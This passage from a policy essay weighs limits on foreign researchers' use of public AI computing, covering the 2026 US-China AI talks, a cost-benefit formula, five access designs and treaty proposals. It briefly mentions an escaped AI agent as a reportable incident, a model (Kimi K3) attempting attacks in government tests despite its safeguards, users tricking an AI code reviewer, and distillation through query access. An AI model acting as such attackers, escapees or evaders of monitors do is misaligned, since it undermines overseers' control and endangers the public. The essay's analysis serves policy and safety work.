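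2 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 14 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. But the group needs 25 H100s at once to hold the model, and with those it could finish the arithmetic in a little over half an hour. The real experiment would take longer, and researchers usually repeat experiments many times.

The foreign partner might not need an account on those chips, because one group could run the model, record the numbers its layers produce, and send the recordings to its partners to analyse. If each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the recordings from one layer for 10 million tokens take up 200 gigabytes, which fit on an ordinary hard drive. This works well for a fixed set of questions, but if each result suggests a new experiment, the partner has to keep asking someone else to run the model.

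A service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric is a compromise. Users send small experiments to a model on a remote cluster and get back the results, without managing the chips. The operator could in principle let foreign researchers study an open model this way without letting them use the cluster for other work, though it would have to check the code they sent.

Large training experiments are harder to divide between research groups. Researchers may need to train several versions of a model from an early stage to learn whether a safety method still works as models grow. A group without a cluster can suggest the design and study the finished models, but it cannot change the training to investigate a surprising result. For trials of verification tools, officials from both countries must be able to inspect the same machines, though a small, isolated cluster would probably be enough.

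### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have cooperated on AI much less than their researchers have. The two governments held a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The US and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations, and called the exchanges candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called this the countries' first AI dialogue, overlooking the Geneva meeting. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents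 that threatened national security.

Presidents Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit later that month. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text still used "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

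The White House did not define "incident", so each government can decide for itself whether an escaped AI agent or a failed safety test is serious enough to report. Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could settle this sort of question at little risk.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen about a week later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent afterwards announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions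 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

The exchange on testing comes closest to alignment research, and its risks depend on what officials share. They would give away very little by describing when they test a model, who sees the results and what would make them advise against its release. If they also compared the techniques that bring out a model's best hacking performance, each side could learn ways to improve its own models.

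## Would limits on shared compute cost more than they prevent?

A government that shuts foreign researchers out of its public computers gives up some alignment research to prevent some misuse. Nobody has measured either amount. But each side relies on a few claims that are easier to judge one at a time, and some are much better supported than others.

### The case for restricting access

Supporters of a limit need all four of these claims to be true:

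1. Time on a shared computer can add to a dangerous capability.
2. The user could not easily get the same help elsewhere.
3. The limit would stop that user.
4. The lost alignment research would be worth less than the prevented harm.

Shared compute can add to a dangerous capability. Nobody could secretly train a leading model on an ordinary allocation, but three GPU-hours are enough to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights. Bucknall and colleagues accept that people could use shared chips to build deliberately harmful systems if the operator lacks suitable safeguards.

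It is much harder to show that such a person needs the public computer. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour. The fine-tuning run then costs about $9, and the largest British entry allocation, 10,000 GPU-hours, is worth $30,000. A foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group can easily pay $30,000, but a doctoral student in a department with no cloud budget cannot. Withdrawing free computing time would therefore mostly affect people with little money and barely affect a hostile state. Bucknall and colleagues also think that shared infrastructure may add very little to the world's AI capabilities, because so much already exists.

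There are exceptions. A public facility might offer things money cannot readily buy, such as the weights of a closed model, a biological test with expert answers, or daily advice from people who run large experiments. Some users, such as a sanctioned institute in Iran, cannot legally rent American chips. If governments make cloud companies check their customers more strictly, a public computer will become more useful to anyone who fails those checks.

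A limit may not stop the people it is meant for. Checks on nationality or employment keep out ineligible applicants who tell the truth, but someone planning misuse can hide a second job or ask an eligible colleague to run the program. Governments also could not watch all the alternatives to shared compute. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s worldwide. Screening still has some value, since NSF found ineligible users on ACCESS, and an opportunist may give up after one refusal.

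Critics of restriction usually underrate the argument that limits on shared compute might end relatively few projects. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, many experiments need only a few chips, and partners can often exchange code and recordings without sharing a machine.

### The case for openness

Opponents of limits also need four claims to be true:

1. Foreign researchers want to do alignment work that requires a shared computer.
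2. They could not do it elsewhere.
3. Excluding them would end or seriously weaken the work.
4. The lost work would have reduced the risk from AI.

Some alignment work needs shared compute, mainly studies of the internal workings of large open models, large training experiments, and trials of ways to check how chips are used. This work is a minority of the field, but it includes experiments that meetings or smaller models cannot replace.

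Supporters of openness claim that excluded researchers have nowhere else to go, but they also argue that a determined rival can simply rent chips. Both claims can be true only while nobody offers to pay for the researchers' computing. If chips are that easy to rent, a funder could rent them for excluded researchers too, as the British Alignment Project does with its cloud credits.

A project can also continue after one person is excluded, because an American colleague may be able to run the experiments, though perhaps more slowly or less well. The damage is greatest when the excluded person has a rare skill or when the partners cannot plan the experiments in advance.

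The weakest claim is that the lost work would have reduced the risk from AI. For that, the researchers would have had to find something true that others were unlikely to find soon, and a developer would have had to use it. Most papers in any field probably fail at least one of these tests. Some safety findings also make models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. At a National Academies workshop, the China specialist Anna Puglisi disputed the view that the United States needs China in order to work on global problems. She did not advocate ending all collaboration, but wanted any remaining collaboration to be transparent and reciprocal.

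The best reply is that Chinese developers need the safety methods. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in the British and American tests, and no American rule can make Moonshot improve them. A Chinese researcher who has helped to develop a safeguard is probably better placed than a stranger to persuade a Chinese company to adopt it. This is a plausible argument for joint work on safeguards that developers can readily use, but a much weaker one for joint papers in general.

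### A formula for comparing the two

The benefit and cost of a limit over one year can be written as:

benefit = chance of misuse × counterfactual share × harm

cost = number of projects lost × safety value of each project

The chance of misuse here means the chance that the limit would stop someone who would otherwise have misused the computer. The counterfactual share is the part of the resulting capability that this person could gain only by using that computer. The number of projects lost should likewise exclude any that could move to another computer without much damage.

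The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose the chance of misuse is 1 per cent a year, the counterfactual share is 2 per cent and the harm would be $10 billion. Suppose also that the limit ends 10 projects a year, each with a safety value of $500,000.

benefit = 0.01 × 0.02 × $10 billion = $2 million

cost = 10 × $500,000 = $5 million

With these numbers, the limit causes two and a half times as much loss as it prevents. Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, changing any one of them by more than a factor of two and a half can reverse the result.

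| Input | Invented value | The limit is worthwhile if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse | 1 per cent a year | above 2.5 per cent |
| Counterfactual share | 2 per cent | above 5 per cent |
| Harm | $10 billion | above $25 billion |
| Projects lost | 10 a year | below 4 |
| Safety value of each project | $500,000 | below $200,000 |

The counterfactual share is the input most likely to reverse the answer in practice, because it varies so much with what the facility offers. To use invented figures again, the share might be 0.1 per cent for ordinary chips and a model that anyone can download, which would reduce the benefit of the limit to $100,000. It might be 50 per cent for unpublished expert answers to a biological test, which would raise the benefit to $50 million.

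Officials can check whether the same chips, model and data are available elsewhere, whereas the likelihood of misuse is hard to estimate. The Corson panel included a similar question in its fourth criterion in 1982, but allowed only a yes or no answer.

Pointing out how terrible an AI catastrophe would be does less to settle the matter than it may seem. If the harm is larger, a project that helps to prevent it is worth more as well. Suppose each project lowers the chance of the same catastrophe by a small amount, *r*. Its safety value is then *r* times the harm, the harm appears on both sides of the comparison, and it cancels out. The limit is worthwhile only if:

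chance of misuse × counterfactual share > number of projects lost × *r*

A value of $500,000 against a harm of $10 billion gives an *r* of one in 20,000. The limit becomes worthwhile if *r* is below one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate *r* for a real alignment project precisely enough to distinguish those two values, so the weakest claim in the case for openness also makes the formula's result uncertain. The harm cancels out only if it is the same on both sides of the comparison. If the limit would prevent a hacking attack and the lost projects concern humans losing control of AI, each harm needs its own estimate.

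The answer also depends on how broad the limit is. Suppose a ban on one nationality ends 100 projects a year, while a review of individual proposals ends three, and both stop the same misuse. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the lost projects cost $50 million under the ban and $1.5 million under the review, and the benefit is $2 million in either case. The ban therefore costs more than it prevents, while the review is worthwhile if it costs less than $500,000 to run.

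### Five designs

Governments have at least five ways to limit access, and they can combine them.

| Design | What the operator checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by nationality | Passport | Shuts out many people with no tie to a foreign government and misses people of other nationalities who have one |
| Exclusion by employer or listed institution | Current posts, compared with government lists | Second jobs are hard to find, and a listing covers harmless subjects too |
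| Review by project | Research plan, team and computing needs | Takes time and expertise, and a dishonest user can depart from the plan |
| Secure site | Everything that leaves the machine | Expensive, and awkward for remote partners |
| Query-only access | Questions and answers | Users cannot study or change the weights |

Barring users by nationality is easy to administer, but a university that accepts such a limit can lose the fundamental research exclusion, unless the government imposed the limit as a security condition on research it funds.

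Exclusion by employer is at least based on a current obligation to a foreign organisation. It suits cases where the employer itself is the concern, such as a military university. It works less well for a large civilian university that does some defence research, because the operator treats the university's linguists and missile engineers alike.

Project review addresses the purpose of the work more directly. *Balancing Research Security and Openness*, in Issues in Science and Technology, favours precise and legally fair reviews of individual cases over treating any Chinese citizen as a possible spy. Such reviews are difficult for a computing centre because harmful and protective fine-tuning may differ only in their training examples.

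Automated review might help. Scher, who writes about enforcing an international ban on some AI research, suggests that an AI system could screen code and research documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see confidential details. A public computing centre could examine training examples in a similar way, but it would have to ensure that the check was always run and that users could not trick the AI reviewer. Scher also suggests registering sensitive research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication. Reviewing papers would be risky for universities, since they can also lose the fundamental research exclusion if a funder has the power to forbid publication.

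At a secure site, researchers can run and modify a model, but the operator controls what they take away. A model with a trillion weights fills about 2,000 gigabytes. If the site let each project remove 10 gigabytes a month, one project would need nearly 17 years to copy out the whole file. The same limit would also obstruct honest work. In the earlier example, the recordings from one layer of such a model filled 200 gigabytes, so a team would have to analyse them at the site. A site also cannot stop people from remembering a useful method.

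Query-only access is a simpler way to protect the weights, because users receive only answers, but it does not prevent distillation. The Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 started from about 5,000 answers, and an ordinary safety test can easily need that many.

### Three researchers

The designs produce very different results for three plausible users. The table shows the results if an operator uses each design alone and the nationality rule bars only Chinese citizens.

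| Design | Chinese doctoral student at an American university, studying an open model | Fudan University co-author working remotely | Allied government scientist testing a model's biological skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by nationality | Excluded | Excluded if a Chinese citizen | Admitted |
| Exclusion by employer or listed institution | Admitted | Excluded | Admitted |
| Review by project | Probably admitted | Depends on the task | Admitted if the reviewers can handle sensitive material |
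| Secure site | Admitted, with little gain in security | Cannot log in, but could receive approved results | Admitted, and well suited to the work |
| Query-only access | Cannot do the study | Can test how the model behaves | Can do simple tests, if the operator turns off the model's safeguards |

A ban on Chinese citizens would prevent very little in the student's case, because anyone can download the model and the student's American colleagues could run the same experiments. But it might end the project, since the student probably has no other access to enough chips. A secure site would mostly protect weights that are already public. Project review would suit this case better, perhaps with an extra check if the student plans to fine-tune the model to behave dangerously.

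The Fudan case depends more on what work the co-author would do. Analysing recordings of an open model's internal activity would teach the co-author little that they could not learn in Shanghai with enough chips. Helping to develop an unpublished way to get better hacking results from a model would teach them much more. Exclusion by institution treats both tasks the same. A nationality rule has a different fault, because it would admit a British citizen who worked in the same Fudan laboratory. Neither NAIRR nor ACCESS would currently admit the co-author.

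The allied scientist is probably the most trustworthy of the three, but handles the most dangerous material. Both exclusion rules would admit this scientist regardless of how the test answers are stored or who else can read the results. A secure site could keep the expert answers from the model's developer and the weights from the scientist. Query-only access would be cheaper, but the operator might see the questions in its logs.

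A rule that treats all foreigners alike would create the opposite problem. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order stopped everyone abroad, including allied organisations, from using two Anthropic models. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments publish their criteria for such restrictions in advance. They also want governments to encourage AI companies to build special access schemes for allied countries' cyber security agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams. These schemes would continue when general access stops. The same reasoning applies to biological testers, though they are not on the list.

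These cases suggest that controls should depend on the material, which a citizenship rule does not take into account. An employer check and a short project review would be enough for most work on open models, while secure sites are worth their cost for closed weights and sensitive tests.

### What officials, universities and scholars propose

The broadest official proposals do not make that distinction. The White House budget office's proposed rule would extend NASA's ban on bilateral work with China to every federal agency, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The proposal drew nearly half a million comments. The Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 per cent negative, although people who object to a rule are more likely to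 comment on it.

The bill that John Moolenaar introduced in May 2026 would restrict ordinary academic work with blacklisted Chinese organisations. Science and Technology Daily's *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), citing *Science* magazine, lists joint papers, data sharing, staff exchanges and joint supervision of students among the activities the bill would prohibit. An American professor could not use federal money to co-supervise a student with a colleague at Fudan, even if the student's work involved no computing.

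Many academics reject this approach altogether. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist, told *Science* that NSF's ban and the budget office's rule would only harm American science, according to Ifeng. Denis Simon, a former executive vice-chancellor of Duke Kunshan University in China, feared that politicians would keep adding names to the lists. The Pentagon's list grew less than two weeks later, which supports Simon's concern but does not show that the additions were unjustified.

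Wagner and Simon offer a more detailed alternative, which would sort research fields by the kind, likelihood and possible consequences of their risks. Green fields would be fully open. Yellow fields would be open mainly to allies, and researchers would register their projects. Red fields would be classified or limited to Americans. Universities' research security officers would decide individual cases in yellow fields, with advice from government agencies. Researchers could also petition to work with leading foreign researchers in a field, including Chinese ones.

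Wagner and Simon take the red tier largely from existing government lists of critical technologies, one of which includes artificial intelligence as a whole. They also put a field in the red tier if its possible consequences are catastrophic, however unlikely, and much of AI could meet that test. Unless somebody separates the safer kinds of AI research from the rest, their plan to protect openness could limit American alignment researchers to working with other Americans.

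Chen (2026), in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap*, reported that Chinese researchers at Fudan also wanted a clear line between security and development, along with continuous dialogue. The article appeared on 23 July, the day the Pentagon listed their university. In November, experts in Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable* still disagreed about whether the United States should become more open or more closed to China in science.

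Gomes's warning about restricting access without a supervised alternative applies particularly well to public computers. His example of such an alternative is subsidised, monitored cloud computing. A public research computer already fits that description, because its operator knows who the users are and keeps records of their jobs.

Other scholars propose new international facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a project led by the United States and its allies to build large computing clusters and train leading models. Members would fall into three tiers that reflect how much they pay and determine how much technology they receive. The paper calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Bucknall and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that rivals might share a cluster for safety research and use it to test ways of verifying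 what chips are doing. The two proposals conflict less than they appear to, because the first concerns training the most powerful models, and sharing that work would give a rival far more than sharing a small cluster for safety experiments would.

### Agreed limits on dangerous research

Governments could also restrict the dangerous research itself, whoever does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a draft of such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans until it could proceed safely. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement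 harder to verify. Nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

These limits would make public computing centres more important. An alignment group needs 25 H100s just to load a trillion-weight model, so it would have to work at a monitored site, and a public centre is an obvious choice. The largest British entry allocation provides about 1.4 × 10²² operations. A project that used all of it on one training run would slightly exceed the lower threshold and need approval.

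The treaty would do little about harmful fine-tuning. A three-hour run on a 70-billion-weight model uses about 2,400 times fewer operations than the lower threshold, if inspectors count the run by itself. Scher and colleagues set out to solve a different problem, but operators of shared computers would still need their own rules for fine-tuning.

The definition of prohibited research would matter a great deal for alignment, because a new way to train a model to follow instructions could be a safety method, a capability advance or both. In his later study of enforcement, Scher deliberately leaves open where to draw the line. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If penalties deterred research nearly that much, some alignment researchers whose work resembled the prohibited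 kind would probably stop too.

Such an agreement would at least apply the same limits to American and Chinese researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and currently has no political support.

### Deterrence, retaliation and Chinese computers

The formula counts projects that a rule ends, but people also abandon projects that the rule allows. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes an experiment with 7,154 scientists in the United States. Each read a research proposal that had passed peer review and included a partner in either Germany or China. When the partner was in Germany, 48 per cent supported the proposal unconditionally, compared with 30 per cent for the same proposal with a partner in China.

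Only 4.5 per cent of scientists would have refused to fund the Chinese version, while about 66 per cent would have funded it with safeguards, most often a ban on military ties. About half also wanted conditions on the German version. These answers are evidence of suspicion, but they also suggest that more scientists support reviewing projects than banning partners. The proposals concerned batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, so the results for AI might differ.

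Caution can turn a narrow rule into a broad one, as happened at NeurIPS in March 2026. The conference's handbook linked to an American government tool covering many kinds of sanctioned organisation, which implied that researchers from Chinese companies such as Huawei could not take part. NeurIPS (2026) later apologised and explained that the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference was legally required to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers.

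NeurIPS reversed the policy after four days, but the retaliation lasted longer. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology withdrew travel funding and refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements, and it kept that position after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit papers for fear of looking politically incorrect at home. Chinese scientific bodies also began asking how domestic AI conferences could compete.

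These effects can greatly increase the cost in the formula. If a limit deters one more project for every project it ends, the hypothetical cost of $5 million becomes $10 million. Retaliation can also continue after a government withdraws the limit, so officials cannot treat a limit as an experiment that they can simply reverse.

Partners may also turn to Chinese computers. The Quincy Institute warns that the United States would lose influence and see less of the latest science if China became the centre of international research. This seems possible for alignment, even though China has much less AI computing power overall, because a few dozen chips would be enough to attract many academic groups. A project that moved to Chinese computers would survive, so the limit would do less harm to safety research. But American officials would no longer have records of what the project's members ran,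 and any unpublished method might reach Chinese colleagues first.

There is little evidence so far that alignment researchers are making this move, and conditions in China may deter some of them. ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security* (2025), an essay by the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang, describes Chinese scientists' complaints about internet censorship, corruption in research funding and compulsory political classes. Wang thinks such complaints help explain why so many Chinese students still choose the United States. But a professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking University had become very hard to find.
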